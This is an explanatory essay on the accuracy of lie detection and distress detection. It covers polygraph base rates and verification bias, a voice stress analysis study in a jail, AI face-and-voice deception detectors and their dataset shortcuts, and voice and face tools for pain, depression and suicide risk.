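Supporters of the polygraph say that the comparison question test is at least 90% accurate, and that the Council's own analysis supports them. Iacono and Ben-Shakhar (2019) reviewed the research published since 2003 in *Current status of forensic lie detection with the comparison question technique*. They argue that supporters have misrepresented the Council's report, that the quality of research has changed little, and that the test's true error rate is still unknown. In 2021 they replied to another researcher's estimate in *Fallacies in the estimation of the validity of the Comparison Question Polygraph*.

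Much of the dispute concerns how field studies determine whether a suspect was lying. Researchers often have to rely on confessions, but a confession may itself result from the polygraph test, because examiners commonly interrogate people who fail.

Suppose examiners test 200 suspects, half of them guilty, with a machine that is no better than a coin toss. Fifty guilty and 50 innocent people fail. The examiners interrogate all 100, and 20 of the guilty people confess. The 50 guilty people who passed go home, and nobody learns that the machine was wrong about them. The 50 innocent people who failed do not confess, so their cases stay unresolved. A researcher who later collects the cases with confessions will find 20 guilty people, all of whom failed the test, so the machine will seem to have caught 100% of the liars when it caught only half.

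The results for innocent people can mislead in a similar way. If an examiner tests several suspects in a case and stops when one fails and confesses, the confession clears those who had already passed. If an innocent person fails and investigators close the case because they believe that person is guilty, the error never enters the researcher's sample.

This is an extreme example. Real cases sometimes include independent evidence, such as stolen goods in a suspect's home, which can expose a wrong result. But a high score in a field study is weak evidence that the test is accurate unless the researchers could also have found out about its mistakes.

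Software can produce the same illusion without any interrogation. Suppose an assistant asks "Are you sure?" only when its voice model classifies a user's "fine" as reluctant. Every user who then says no will be someone the model flagged. If the developers rely on those answers, they will never find a reluctant user the model missed, so its sensitivity will look perfect.

### Ten spies among 10,000 employees

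Even an accurate test can be a poor way to find something rare. The National Research Council imagined a polygraph with an accuracy index of 0.90, higher than it expected from any polygraph in the field. It set the threshold to catch 80% of guilty people, which would also wrongly flag about 16% of innocent ones. It then compared two groups.

| | 10,000 employees, including 10 spies | 10,000 criminal suspects, half of them guilty |
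|---|---|---|
| Guilty people flagged | 8 | 4,000 |
| Guilty people missed | 2 | 1,000 |
| Innocent people flagged | About 1,600 | About 800 |
| Share of flagged people who are guilty | 0.5% | 83% |

The share in the last row is the positive predictive value. If *s* is the sensitivity, *f* is the share of innocent people the test wrongly flags and *b* is the base rate, then

positive predictive value = *sb* / (*sb* + *f*(1 − *b*))

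For the employees, *b* is 0.001, so the value is 0.0008 / (0.0008 + 0.1598), or 0.5%. The machine and the examiners are equally accurate in both groups, so the difference comes entirely from the base rate.

An agency could reduce false alarms by failing only people with very suspicious charts. On the Council's assumptions, a threshold strict enough to reduce them to about 40 would catch only two of the ten spies, and about 95% of the people who failed would still be innocent. The agency could also retest the 1,600 people who failed the original test, but someone who failed because the relevant questions frightened her would probably be frightened again.

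Real base rates may be even lower. The Council mentions one major spy caught among perhaps 100,000 agents in the FBI's history. Leaks of classified information are probably much more common than spying, so a test for leakers would have a higher positive predictive value than one for spies.

The test is also less accurate when used for screening. The examiner does not know what an employee may have done, so he has to ask general questions, such as whether she has ever mishandled classified information. An employee who once left her computer unlocked while she went to the toilet may not know whether "no" is a truthful answer. General questions also resemble the comparison questions, so a difference between her reactions to the two kinds is weaker evidence of deception.

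Because of the false alarms, an agency has to investigate hundreds of loyal people or damage their careers. Defense One (2025) describes how agencies have stalled clearances because an examiner noticed a strong reaction, even when nobody found any disqualifying conduct. Spies who pass may be an even greater danger, since officials who trust the test may relax other precautions around them. The Council concluded that the polygraph was not accurate enough for the Department of Energy to rely on it for screening employees.

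An assistant that listens for reluctance would face the same arithmetic if only one in 1,000 of a user's approvals were reluctant.

### Voice stress analysis in an Oklahoma jail

Criticism of the polygraph encouraged interest in cheaper alternatives such as voice stress analysis, which requires only a recording of someone speaking. Makers of the software generally say it detects tiny tremors in the voice that come from the stress of trying to deceive, and do not claim that it detects lies directly. The National Institute of Justice's *Voice Stress Analysis* (2008) reports that the maker of one program said more than 1,400 US law enforcement agencies used it.

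Damphousse, Pointon and colleagues (2007), in *Assessing the Validity of Voice Stress Analysis Tools in a Jail Setting*, tested that program, CVSA, and a competitor, LVA. Earlier experiments had used trivial lies, and supporters objected that people with nothing to lose would feel no stress. The researchers therefore interviewed 319 men who had entered the Oklahoma County jail within the previous day. The questions, which both manufacturers had approved, covered marijuana use in the past 30 days and use of four other drugs in the past 72 hours. Each man then gave a urine sample, which the researchers used to check his answers.

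On average across the five drugs, the programs flagged 15% of the lies and 8.5% of the truthful answers. LVA flagged 21% of the lies and CVSA 8%. A program that flagged answers at random would flag lies and truthful answers at the same rate. For four of the five drugs, the difference between the two rates was small enough to be luck, and for the fifth, PCP, very few men had lied.

Overall accuracy is as misleading here as it was for the hypothetical email detector. Using CVSA, the researchers were right about 83% of 844 answers, but a program that never flagged anyone would have been right about 90% of them.

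The manufacturers' own experts also did poorly when they interpreted the recordings, so inexperienced operators don't explain the poor results. When the researchers pooled all the answers, LVA's experts caught 4% of the lies, compared with the researchers' 15%. CVSA's expert caught about as many as the researchers did, 19%, but could not interpret about half of the recordings. The experts and the researchers often disagreed about the same answer, with correlations between 0.11 and 0.52.

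A urine test is an imperfect check on whether someone lied about drug use. A heavy marijuana user who stopped five weeks before his arrest could truthfully deny using it in the past 30 days and still test positive. But if the program were good at detecting lies, a few such cases could hardly make it look inaccurate.

The programs may have worked in another way, by discouraging the men from lying. The researchers told them that a computer would detect deceptive answers, and only 14% of those who tested positive for a drug had denied using any. In a 2003 study at the same jail, without the software, 40% had. Psychologists use the term "bogus pipeline effect" for people's tendency to answer more honestly when they believe a machine can check what they say, whether or not it can.

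Damphousse and colleagues did not randomly assign men to be interviewed with or without the software, so the gap may have other causes. The two studies took place about three years apart, and the 2003 interview lasted 20 minutes while the other lasted five. The men in both studies also knew that a urine test would follow. The gap also varied by drug. In the earlier study, 33% of marijuana users denied using it, compared with 11% in the later one. Among cocaine users, the share who denied using it fell only from 52% to 46%.

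The polygraph probably benefits from the same belief. The Federation of American Scientists notes that many people volunteer damaging information when an examiner asks them to explain a reaction. Officials may count such admissions as successes, but the National Research Council found no evidence that the polygraph produces more of them than a fake machine that people believe is real. The admissions may also concern things the agency has little reason to care about, such as drug use decades earlier. Pressure from a supposed lie detector can also produce false statements. The National Institute of Justice mentions reports of false confessions in investigations that used voice stress analysis.

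A detector that works only because people believe in it will probably stop working once they learn how inaccurate it is. The belief can also change what the detector measures. People who know software is scoring their voices for reluctance may try to sound more cheerful, which would make their voices a worse guide to what they want.

### The Pentagon's plans

The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, which vets people for US security clearances, is now trying to modernise the polygraph. It runs the National Center for Credibility Assessment, which sets standards for training federal polygraph examiners. Biometric Update's *Eye-movement deception detection studied as part of Pentagon's vetting modernization* reports that the agency has funded research on a system that would measure people's eyes as they answer on-screen questions and give each person a credibility score.

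In *Has the Pentagon given up on AI polygraph analysis of trustworthiness?*, Sternstein (2026) reports that declassified slides and earlier official statements indicate the Pentagon was also preparing AI tools, as of July 2026, to estimate trustworthiness from text, voices and faces. Lawyers, scientists and AI auditors criticised the idea.

In a statement on 30 September, DCSA said that its current polygraph research does not involve coding facial movements, looking for micro-expressions (very brief facial expressions), analysing voices, or using generative AI or large language models. The agency said it would keep monitoring such technologies in case they became useful. Sternstein points out that it did not address other models in the slides, which researchers had been developing to find patterns of "deceptive speech" in spoken and written language.

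AI could make polygraph scoring more consistent, since two examiners may interpret the same chart differently. In 2003 the National Research Council thought computer scoring might improve accuracy modestly but found no proof that it had. Models have improved a lot since then, but even a better model could not distinguish an honest employee's fear from a liar's if their bodies responded in the same way.

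A model would also need examples of people whose honesty its developers had established independently. The Council found that federal agencies did not collect their screening data in a form suitable for measuring accuracy. An agency's files may show who failed and who confessed, but they seldom identify people who lied and passed. A model trained on such files could therefore score very well without catching any spies the examiners had missed.

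## Can AI tell from face and voice that someone is lying?

A camera and a microphone can record someone at an airport gate or during a video call, without a polygraph's straps and sensors. Researchers have built software that labels a few seconds of a person's face and voice as "lie" or "truth". This software can work only if liars look or sound different from people telling the truth.

### How different do liars look and sound?

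In 2003 the psychologist Bella DePaulo and colleagues combined earlier experiments on 158 possible cues to deception. They found that liars tended to give fewer details, sound tenser, press their lips together and raise their chins, according to *Benchmarking Cross-Domain Audio-Visual Deception Detection* (Guo, Yu and colleagues, 2024).

Most of the differences were tiny. DePaulo and colleagues expressed each one as *d*, the gap between the average liar and the average truth-teller divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much people vary. The median *d* was about 0.10. Vocal tension had a *d* of 0.26, and eye contact, one of the signs that convinced Victor Escalon of Melissa Lucio's guilt, had a *d* of 0.01.

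Loconte, Festor and colleagues (2026), in *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection*, give a formula for converting such a gap into accuracy when half of the statements are lies:

accuracy = Φ(*d*/2)

Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value. An observer using a typical cue, with a *d* of 0.10, would be right 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The figure would be 55% for vocal tension and 50% for eye contact.

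Even these figures may be too high. In 2019 Timothy Luke showed with simulations that small studies and the tendency to publish only positive results could have greatly inflated many published effects. He concluded that researchers could not tell which cues were real.

People are poor at detecting lies, as such weak cues would suggest. In 2006 Charles Bond and DePaulo combined the judgments of more than 24,000 people and found an average accuracy of 54%. The judges recognised 61% of truths but only 47% of lies, because people tend to assume that others are honest. They did better when they could hear the speaker than when they could only see them.

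Software might still do better than people. It can measure movements too small or brief for an observer to notice, and it can combine many weak cues. Loconte and colleagues cite an estimate that the best combination of cues could in theory reach about 68% accuracy.

### Microexpressions and airport screening

Paul Ekman, the basic emotion theorist, argued that liars give themselves away through microexpressions, which reveal a hidden emotion for a fraction of a second. According to The Skeptic's *Digital deception detection doesn't work*, his work influenced SPOT, a programme the US Transportation Security Administration (TSA) launched at airports in 2007. Officers watched passengers for 94 signs, including microexpressions, and selected some people for further screening.

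The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported in 2013 that SPOT had cost about $900 million. It cited reviews of more than 400 studies, which found that people identify deception from behaviour no better than chance or only slightly better, and it advised the TSA to limit further funding. The TSA later cut its list to 36 signs. In 2017 the auditors examined the 178 sources that the TSA had cited to support the new list. They found that only three contained valid evidence and that 28 of the 36 signs had no valid support.

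Software with a high-speed camera could catch microexpressions that an officer would miss, but it would find none in most people. In a 2008 experiment, Stephen Porter and Leanne ten Brinke asked people to show, fake or hide their reactions to emotional pictures, then examined the recordings frame by frame. Microexpressions appeared in about 2% of the expressions and in about a fifth of the participants.

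### How software learns to label lies

Most recent systems learn to separate lies from truth using labelled clips, rather than looking for a fixed list of signs. Guo and colleagues describe a typical design. One network processes 64 still images of the face from each clip, a second processes action units, gaze direction and estimated emotion, and a third processes an image of the sound's frequencies. A final network combines the results into *p*, the probability that the clip shows a lie.

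During training, the software adjusts itself to reduce a penalty:

penalty = −[*y* log *p* + (1 − *y*) log(1 − *p*)]

Here *y* is 1 if the label is "lie" and 0 if it is "truth". For a clip labelled "lie", the penalty is about 0.11 if the output is 0.9 and about 2.30 if the output is 0.1. The software can reduce its penalty by using anything that predicts the label, whether or not it has to do with lying. If most of the lies in a collection come from one courtroom, for example, it can do so by recognising the room's wood panelling.

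It therefore matters where the lies come from. *SVC 2025* (Lin, Ma and colleagues, 2025) and *DecepGPT* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describe the main public collections.

| Collection | Clips | Speakers | Share of lies | Source of the lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-life Trial | 121 | 56 | 50% | Statements by defendants and witnesses |
| Bag-of-Lies | 325 | 35 | 50% | Volunteers describing pictures, who chose when to lie |
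| MU3D | 320 | 80 | 50% | Volunteers told to lie about whom they like |
| Box of Lies | 1,049 | 26 | 82% | Guests describing objects in a game on *The Tonight Show* |
| DOLOS | 1,675 | 213 | 54% | Celebrities telling stories on a British comedy game show |
| T4-Deception | 1,695 | 1,695 | 67% | Contestants claiming a false identity on *To Tell the Truth* |

The speakers in most of these collections had little to lose, as in most polygraph experiments, and a comedian on a game show may even enjoy lying. Only the courtroom clips involve serious stakes, but their labels are the least trustworthy.

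### What a model can learn instead of lying

Clips in the courtroom collection were labelled "deceptive" after a guilty verdict and "truthful" after an acquittal or exoneration. But guilty defendants say many true things on the witness stand, and juries sometimes convict innocent people. Under this rule, Lucio's denials would have counted as lies from the day of her conviction.

A model can also infer the label from the setting. Some of the truthful clips are statements by exonerated people from the Innocence Project, an organisation that works to overturn wrongful convictions. A model that learned to tell those recordings from trial footage would label them correctly without detecting honesty.

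Repeated speakers create another shortcut. The 121 clips show only 56 people. If a convicted defendant appears in four clips, three may end up in the training data and one in the test. The model can then get the test clip right by recognising her face or voice.

This also happens when models are trained to detect depression from speech. In *Who is Speaking or Who is Depressed?*, Yeh, Sun and colleagues (2026) varied how many speakers appeared in both the training and test data while keeping the amount of training data the same. The models did much better when speakers overlapped, and their accuracy dropped sharply on new speakers. A large gap remained even with a training method meant to make the models ignore speaker identity.

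*Hidden in Plain Sight* (Miah, Anika and colleagues, 2025) suggests that the same thing may happen in lie detection. Miah and colleagues trained a small neural network on the courtroom clips and separately on MU3D. Using video alone, the network was right on 82% of the courtroom clips but only 54% of the MU3D clips. They suggest that volunteers following instructions can mask the signs that unrehearsed liars show.

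But MU3D also removes the shortcuts, because each person in it tells two truths and two lies in the same laboratory, so neither the face nor the room predicts whether the person is lying. Miah and colleagues balanced truths and lies across their training and test data, but that alone does not keep all of one speaker's clips in the same set. The 82% could therefore come from real signs of lying, from recognising people and places, or from both.

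Small collections also produce unstable scores. A detector that is right 60% of the time in the long run would score between 51% and 69% in most tests on 121 independent clips, and the range is wider when the same speakers appear in several clips. For example, two teams tested a detector called PECL on the courtroom collection (Miah et al.; Huang et al.). One reported 80% accuracy and the other 71%.

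### What happens with unfamiliar clips?

A cross-domain test, which uses clips from a different source than the training data, removes many of these shortcuts because a model can't recognise a defendant or studio it has never seen. In 2024 Guo and colleagues published the first such benchmark for face-and-voice lie detection, using the courtroom clips, Bag-of-Lies, MU3D and a cleaned-up part of Box of Lies.

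Models trained on one collection, with one type of input, averaged 53% to 55% on the others. Guo and colleagues then trained on two or three collections at a time and tried 72 combinations of inputs and methods, with averages from 52% to 61%. The top figure is somewhat inflated, because the best of 72 results usually reflects some luck. Training on three collections was not clearly better than training on two.

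Lin and colleagues organized a contest on this problem, SVC 2025, in which 21 teams submitted final results. The top three scored 62.4%, 60.4% and 58.9%. The runner-up's paper, *Multi-source Multimodal Progressive Domain Adaption for Audio-Visual Deception Detection* (2025), reports 63.4% in the first stage, three points higher than the team scored in the final.

Zhu, Niu and colleagues (2026) report in *SVC 2026* that the leading team in the next contest did better, reaching 71.4%. Its system converted measurements of the face into written descriptions, such as "clearly active" for a muscle movement. A language model then used these descriptions to score the speaker for mental effort, conflicting emotions and suppressed feeling.

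The second and third teams made less progress, scoring about 57%. Their F1 scores, which combine the share of lies a system catches with how often it is right when it flags a lie, were 8 and 11 out of 100. These figures imply that correctly detected lies made up 2% to 3% of all the clips, so almost all of the two systems' correct answers were "truth". Until another team repeats the winner's result on new material, no one can tell how much of it was due to the method.

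DecepGPT, released in March 2026, provides the broadest evidence that transfer to new material is improving. Huang and colleagues took a language model already adapted to recognise emotion from video and sound, and trained it to list visual and audio cues and explain its reasoning before giving a verdict. They also added one component to reduce the influence of individual quirks and another to stop the model from relying on the face or the voice alone.

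The table compares it with two older detectors. In each cell, the first figure is accuracy after training on the same collection, and the second is accuracy after training only on the other two collections.

| Detector | DOLOS | Bag-of-Lies | MU3D |
|---|---|---|---|
| LieNet | 56.5% / 54.4% | 59.8% / 54.7% | 53.5% / 51.1% |
| PECL | 64.8% / 54.5% | 59.5% / 51.3% | 55.3% / 55.4% |
| DecepGPT | 73.2% / 63.5% | 63.5% / 59.6% | 61.3% / 57.2% |

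On unfamiliar collections, DecepGPT averaged 60.1% and PECL 53.7%. Without its two added components, DecepGPT averaged 51.9%, so its advantage seems to come mostly from them. PECL's 54.5% on DOLOS is hardly better than the 53.7% that a program would score there by always answering "lie". DecepGPT clearly beat that but was still wrong about two times in five.

Its written reports make mistakes easier to inspect, since a person can check whether the speaker really looked away. But in a sample that Huang and colleagues examined, some reports described cues that were not in the video.

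Huang and colleagues also assembled T4-Deception, the largest collection in the earlier table, from the American, German, Vietnamese and Bulgarian versions of *To Tell the Truth*. In each round, three contestants claim to be the same person, and the show later reveals which one is honest, so the labels don't depend on a jury. No contestant appears in more than one clip, so a model cannot succeed by memorizing faces.

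DecepGPT averaged 62.6% when it was trained and tested on the same country, and 57.7% when it was tested on a different one. Two-thirds of the clips are lies, so a program that always answered "lie" would score 66.7%, more than DecepGPT scored in any pairing of countries. The model may still have learned something, because a detector that caught 60% of the lies and recognized 70% of the truths would be somewhat useful but would score only 63.3% on this mix. The Vietnamese and Bulgarian results are very uncertain because those versions supplied only 66 and 51 clips.

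The same model scored 87.8% on the courtroom clips, probably because that collection has all the shortcuts that T4-Deception lacks. Defendants are unlikely to be so much easier to read than game-show contestants.

### Do general-purpose models do any better?

Miah and colleagues tested whether general-purpose AI models, which are trained on far more material than any lie detector, can recognise deception without special training. They gave two models that accept video, LLaVA-NeXT-Video and Qwen2-VL, silent clips from the courtroom collection and MU3D, and both models' accuracy was between 50% and 52%. Adding the transcript raised accuracy to about 64% on the courtroom clips but barely helped on MU3D.

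These models may have missed small movements because they sample few images. Qwen2-VL was trained on video at two frames per second, while Miah and colleagues' small network used ten. In one case, LLaVA-NeXT-Video described a woman as making "minimal hand gestures" when human annotators had recorded complex hand movements.

OpenAI's GPT-4o was given transcripts and some labelled examples, but no video or audio. It was right on 80% of the courtroom clips and 56% of the MU3D clips. Huang and colleagues gave GPT-4o video but no examples, and it scored 66% on DOLOS, 57% on Bag-of-Lies and 54% on MU3D.

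Markowitz and Levine (2025) ran 12 studies with Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, reported in *The (in)efficacy of AI personas in deception detection experiments*. The model played personas that judged recordings of real people. The studies involved more than 19,000 of these "AI participants", according to *Can AI tell when someone's lying?* (Higley, 2025), an account by Michigan State University, where Markowitz works.

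In one study the model correctly identified 85.8% of the lies but only 19.5% of the truths. Its balanced accuracy, the average of the two rates, was

(85.8% + 19.5%) / 2 = 52.65%

The model was therefore barely better than a coin toss. It flagged most of the liars because it flagged almost everyone. If 10% of the speakers in a group were lying, about 10.6% of the people it flagged would be liars, so a flag would be almost no evidence that someone was lying.

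The AI's bias depended on the situation. Its accuracy was highest, at 57.7%, when people talked about their feelings for friends, and it tended to label them truthful. According to the preprint of the study, it labeled more than three-quarters of the people questioned about cheating as guilty. It did worse than chance on interviews in which human judges had been right more than 70% of the time. When the researchers made lies as rare as they are in everyday life, its accuracy fell to 15.9%.

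GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash date from 2024, and newer models have had some testing. In *What People Choose Not to Say*, Bian, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested Alibaba's Qwen3-Omni, which takes in both video and sound, on the courtroom clips. Without special training, it was right on 64 of the 121 clips (53%). After training on films and on recordings of Werewolf, a party game in which some players hide their roles, it was right on 75 (62%). It had not yet trained on courtroom clips, so this is some evidence that skills learned from actors and players carry over to real cases, although the gain was only 11 clips. Further training on courtroom material raised its accuracy to 69%.

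None of these studies tested the most capable models available in late 2026, which may notice more of what is in a clip.

### Words and checkable facts

Like emotion models, lie detectors that process a voice may rely partly on the words. Qwen3-Omni can recognize spoken words, and even the sound-only version of Miah and colleagues' small network used measurements from Whisper, a model built to transcribe speech. That version scored 60% on MU3D, compared with 54% for video and 64% for the transcript.

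Words seem to carry more information than faces. Loconte and colleagues combined the results of 3,653 models that judged only written or transcribed statements, and found an average accuracy of 74.4%. Trained people who look for signs such as sensory detail reach about 70%. Because such different methods reach similar accuracy, Loconte and colleagues suspect a ceiling of 70% to 75%. Large language models, mostly used without training for the task, did slightly worse than simple statistical models.

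Text models can also rely on cues unrelated to lying. Miah and colleagues trained a language model, LLaMA 3.1, to detect fake hotel reviews with 92% accuracy. But the truthful reviews came from travel websites and the fake ones from people paid to write them, so the model may have learned to tell customers from hired writers. Only about 12% of the reports that Loconte and colleagues reviewed used fully verifiable statements. Accuracy fell by about five points on average when researchers tested a model on a new dataset, and in some studies a model trained on one kind of lie did no better than chance on another.

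Loconte and colleagues report that questioning designed to make lying mentally harder raises the accuracy of lie detection from 56% in ordinary interviews to 71%. Another approach is to look for details that someone could check. If a bank teller says she was at the dentist when the money disappeared, the dentist's records could settle the matter, however nervous she looked. Counting such details, without checking them, identifies lies about 60% of the time.

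An example from Bian and colleagues' collection shows how much detecting deception can depend on facts outside the clip. In a scene from the 1935 film *Becky Sharp*, Becky truthfully tells a man that she has something to sell that will interest him, but she hides what it is. Nothing in the 11-second clip reveals this concealment. The labelling system, built on a GPT model, identified it by using the literary source to infer what Becky knew and what the man expected to hear.

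The researchers sorted 29,480 clips in this way into six categories, such as full disclosure, withholding, evasion and fabrication. When two graduate students labelled 100 of the clips with the same background information, their labels matched the system's with a macro-F1 of 84 out of 100. Qwen3-Omni, given only the clips, scored 24 before training on the collection and 39 afterwards. After training, it recognised 16% of the clips in which a speaker was withholding something. The students did not try the task without the background information, so it is unclear how much of the gap comes from the missing information and how much from the model.

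## Is distress easier to detect?

Software may detect distress more reliably than lies. Pain and panic often raise arousal, which listeners judge more easily than whether a feeling is pleasant. Someone who has just broken a leg also seldom tries to hide the pain. Researchers can check the software's results against a known injury, a clinician's interview or the person's own report instead of an observer's impression.

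These reasons apply best to sudden, intense distress. Depressed people tend to speak more slowly and quietly, with longer pauses and a flatter pitch, according to *Voice-Based Screening of Depression and Anxiety Using Machine Learning and Deep Learning*. A system designed to detect agitation would miss them, and one designed to detect flat speech might flag someone who was only tired.

### Scoring pain from the face

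Most software that looks for pain in a face estimates the Prkachin and Solomon Pain Index (PSPI), which combines the strengths of six action units. *SynPAIN* (2025) gives the formula:

PSPI = AU4 + max(AU6, AU7) + max(AU9, AU10) + AU43

AU4 is a lowered brow, AU6 a raised cheek, AU7 tightened eyelids, AU9 a wrinkled nose, AU10 a raised upper lip and AU43 closed eyes. Coders score closed eyes as 0 or 1 and the other movements from 0 to 5, so the index runs from 0 to 16. Suppose a patient lowers her brow (3), raises her cheeks (2), tightens her eyelids (4), raises her upper lip (1) and closes her eyes (1). Her score is 3 + 4 + 1 + 1 = 9.

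Someone who screws up her face at a bad smell could also score 9, because the index describes only the face. *Pain in 3D* (2025), citing earlier research, says the index correlates strongly with patients' own ratings of their pain. Even with a strong correlation across a group, some people may be in severe pain and grimace little. *PainNet* (2025) notes that most systems estimate the index and relatively few estimate patients' own ratings.

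A good result may therefore show only that the software agrees with the formula. *Computer Mediated Automatic Detection of Pain-Related Behavior* describes a system that scored 0.86 for people with dementia and 0.85 for people without it, on the same scale as the polygraph's accuracy index (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). The similar scores are encouraging, but the researchers judged the system against the PSPI, so the scores do not show how well it detected pain.

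In experiments with heat, researchers know when they applied it, so they can check a model's judgments against something other than the face. *Potential applications of artificial intelligence in pain management* reports a 2022 test in which a model had to distinguish the strongest heat from no pain in people it had not been trained on. It was right 73.2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This was the easiest contrast available, and weaker pain would probably be harder to detect.

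Patients who can't describe their pain most need tools that detect it. *Calibration trial of an innovative medical device (NEVVA©)*, a pilot study of intensive-care patients, reports a sensitivity close to 80% and a specificity close to 70%. *Identification of technology-based models and efficacy of digital-based pain facial expression assessment* reports that an app called PainChek Infant was about 91% accurate for infants having vaccinations. Vaccination is a favourable setting because the pain is brief and sharp and has a known cause, whereas a newborn in intensive care may be in pain for hours without an obvious cause.

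People with advanced dementia often can't report pain reliably either. In *Problems of video-based pain detection in patients with dementia*, Kunz, Seuss and colleagues (2017) point out that carers would ideally watch these patients' faces continuously, which no care home can manage. The adult version of PainChek offers spot checks instead. According to Brett and Severn, it combines facial signs with others, such as movement and behaviour, across 42 items.

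PainChek's *Supported App Versions Operating Systems and Devices*, a support page, summarises a study of 103 residents with dementia in five US nursing homes. One rater used the PainChek app while another independently used the Abbey Pain Scale, which also relies on observation. They agreed in 92.6% of cases of no pain, 69.1% of mild pain, 75% of moderate pain and 83.3% of severe pain. Agreement on mild pain fell short of the study's target, and few residents had severe pain. In a separate check, two uses of the app on the same resident gave the same category only about two-thirds of the time. The study excluded anyone who could not move their face normally, for example because of facial palsy, so it provides little evidence about them.

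People in pain don't grimace continuously. *ReMiX-MAE* (2026) analysed clinical pain videos and found that, in a typical recording, almost no frames had a high PSPI, a score of pain-related facial movements. The strong expressions came in short bursts, so software that checked one frame at random would usually have missed them. Some of the calm frames may have been free of pain.

### Depression in the voice

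*Evaluation of an AI-Based Voice Biomarker Tool* (Mazur, Costantino and colleagues, 2025) is one of the largest tests of a voice tool for depression. People recruited through social media answered "How was your day?" for at least 25 seconds and completed the PHQ-9, a nine-item questionnaire on which a score of 10 or more suggests at least moderate depression. The tool, Kintsugi Voice, had to predict from the recording who would score 10 or more. Three of the five authors worked for the tool's maker.

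After training the tool on 10,442 people, the researchers tested it on 4,456 others. It returned no result for 920 of them because its scores were too uncertain. For the rest, its sensitivity was 71.3% and its specificity 73.5%. It identified 74% of the depressed women but only 59% of the depressed men.

About 45% of the participants scored above the threshold, perhaps because depressed people were more willing to take part. In a clinic where 10% of patients were depressed, the positive predictive value would be

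(0.713 × 0.10) / (0.713 × 0.10 + 0.265 × 0.90) = 23%

The table shows what this would mean for 1,000 patients, and also includes the PHQ-9 itself. *Cross-Domain Transfer of Depression Voice Biomarkers Depends on the Outcome Instrument* (Wiley, Schwoebel and colleagues, 2026) cites research that found the PHQ-9 has a sensitivity and specificity of about 85% against a clinician's interview.

| 1,000 patients, 100 of them depressed | Voice tool | PHQ-9 |
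|---|---|---|
| Depressed people flagged | 71 | 85 |
| Depressed people missed | 29 | 15 |
| Other people flagged | About 239 | 135 |
| Share of flagged people who are depressed | 23% | 39% |

The comparison probably makes the voice tool look better than it is, because the tool was judged against the questionnaire rather than an interview. Asking nine questions therefore seems to work better than analysing the voice. But Mazur and colleagues cite estimates that doctors screen for depression in fewer than 4% of primary care visits, and a tool that ran in the background might prompt them to screen more often.

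Kintsugi has since shut down and released its technology to the public, as its founder, Grace Chang, explains in *Kintsugi’s Next Chapter*. Wiley and colleagues tested a released model, trained on about 35,000 people, on new material. It scored about 0.71 on two collections of psychiatric interviews, where 0.5 is chance. With pregnant participants, it scored 0.51 against the PHQ-8, which omits the PHQ-9's question about suicide, and 0.65 against a modified Edinburgh scale, which focuses more on mood.

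The model's output was related to crying, sadness and feeling overwhelmed, but not to the PHQ-8's bodily symptoms, which pregnancy itself can cause. That may explain the difference, but the researchers had not planned this comparison, and only the link with crying remained statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Developers who report that a tool "detects depression" need to specify which questionnaire they checked it against.

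Analyzing speakers' words as well as their voices has not clearly solved the problem. Karlin, Henry and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Phenotyping for Detecting Depression Severity in a Large Payor-Provider System*, tested a system that does both on 671 real calls between health plan members and their case managers. Its sensitivity and specificity against the PHQ-8 were both 72%, and it tended to underrate severe depression. The system's maker employed some of the authors.

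Self-report can also be wrong, because people may play down their symptoms out of shame. Karlin and colleagues asked therapists to listen to 42 calls for which the system and the questionnaire disagreed strongly. The therapists, who knew neither result, agreed with the system twice as often as with the questionnaire. But they judged the same conversations as the system, so they may have shared some of its mistakes.

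### How an interviewer can give away the answer

Software that analyses a conversation can also pick up clues from the other speaker. DAIC-WOZ, a standard collection for depression research, contains 189 interviews by Ellie, an animated character controlled by a hidden person. Burdisso, Reyes-Ramírez and colleagues (2024), in *DAIC-WOZ*, trained a model to detect depression from Ellie's lines alone. It reached a macro-F1 of 0.88 out of 1, compared with 0.85 for the same kind of model given only the participants' words.

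Ellie could ask any participant whether they had been diagnosed with depression. If they said yes, she often asked follow-up questions, such as whether they still went to therapy. A model could therefore identify many depressed participants from those follow-up questions. When Burdisso and colleagues gave another model only the second half of Ellie's lines, where most of these questions came, it scored 0.84, the same as with the whole interview. With only the first half, it scored 0.60.

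*When Consistency Becomes Bias* (Watawana, Burdisso and colleagues, 2026) reports similar leaks in two more collections. In one, a set of Italian interviews, a model scored 0.98 from the interviewers' words and 0.79 from the participants'. On DAIC-WOZ interviews set aside for a final test, the design that had scored 0.85 from participants' words fell to 0.59, and the version using Ellie's lines fell from 0.88 to 0.62. The earlier scores were therefore too high even when the model didn't use Ellie's lines.

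The case-management calls may have had a similar leak. Karlin and colleagues removed the questionnaire from the recordings, but the part of their system that analysed words still received the case manager's side of the conversation. A case manager who had just heard that someone felt hopeless might have offered help, which would have given the system a clue.

### Suicide risk on crisis lines

Callers to a crisis line often say that they are thinking about suicide, so a voice model is useful only if tone adds information to their words. In *Automating multi-label crisis detection in psychological support hotlines with pre-trained models* (2026), Rao, Deng and colleagues studied 1,057 calls to a hotline in Hangzhou, China, about half of them high-risk. Their best transcript-based model reached an F1 of 80 out of 100. Adding audio did not significantly improve performance, and the combined system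 learned to rely almost entirely on the words.

Only about 1.5% of the hotline's actual calls were high-risk. When Rao and colleagues simulated that rate, the transcript model still caught 79% of the high-risk calls and classified about 79% of all calls correctly. These figures imply that only about 5% of the calls it flagged would be high-risk. The model could help staff decide which calls to review first, but it would miss about one high-risk call in five.

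Tone alone can carry some information. In *Acoustic Features for Identifying Suicide Risk in Crisis Hotline Callers*, Su, Jiang and colleagues (2025) used clips of callers talking about suicide to try to separate those with a plan or a recent attempt from those with suicidal thoughts only. With basic measurements such as pitch, their best model was right 49% of the time. With a larger set of measurements, another model was right 75% of the time but missed 24% of the high-risk clips. The researchers kept only 164 of 525 calls, excluding those in which the risk was unclear, which a real crisis line can't do.

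Other studies suggest that tone is a limited guide. *Acoustic and Machine Learning Methods for Speech-Based Suicide Risk Assessment* (2025), a systematic review, describes a system that was 66% accurate from speech alone and 94% with other information about the person. The system that Gao, Fu and colleagues (2025) describe in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Spontaneous Speech-Based Suicide Risk Detection* used both words and sound, and won a contest on detecting adolescents' suicide risk with 74% accuracy.

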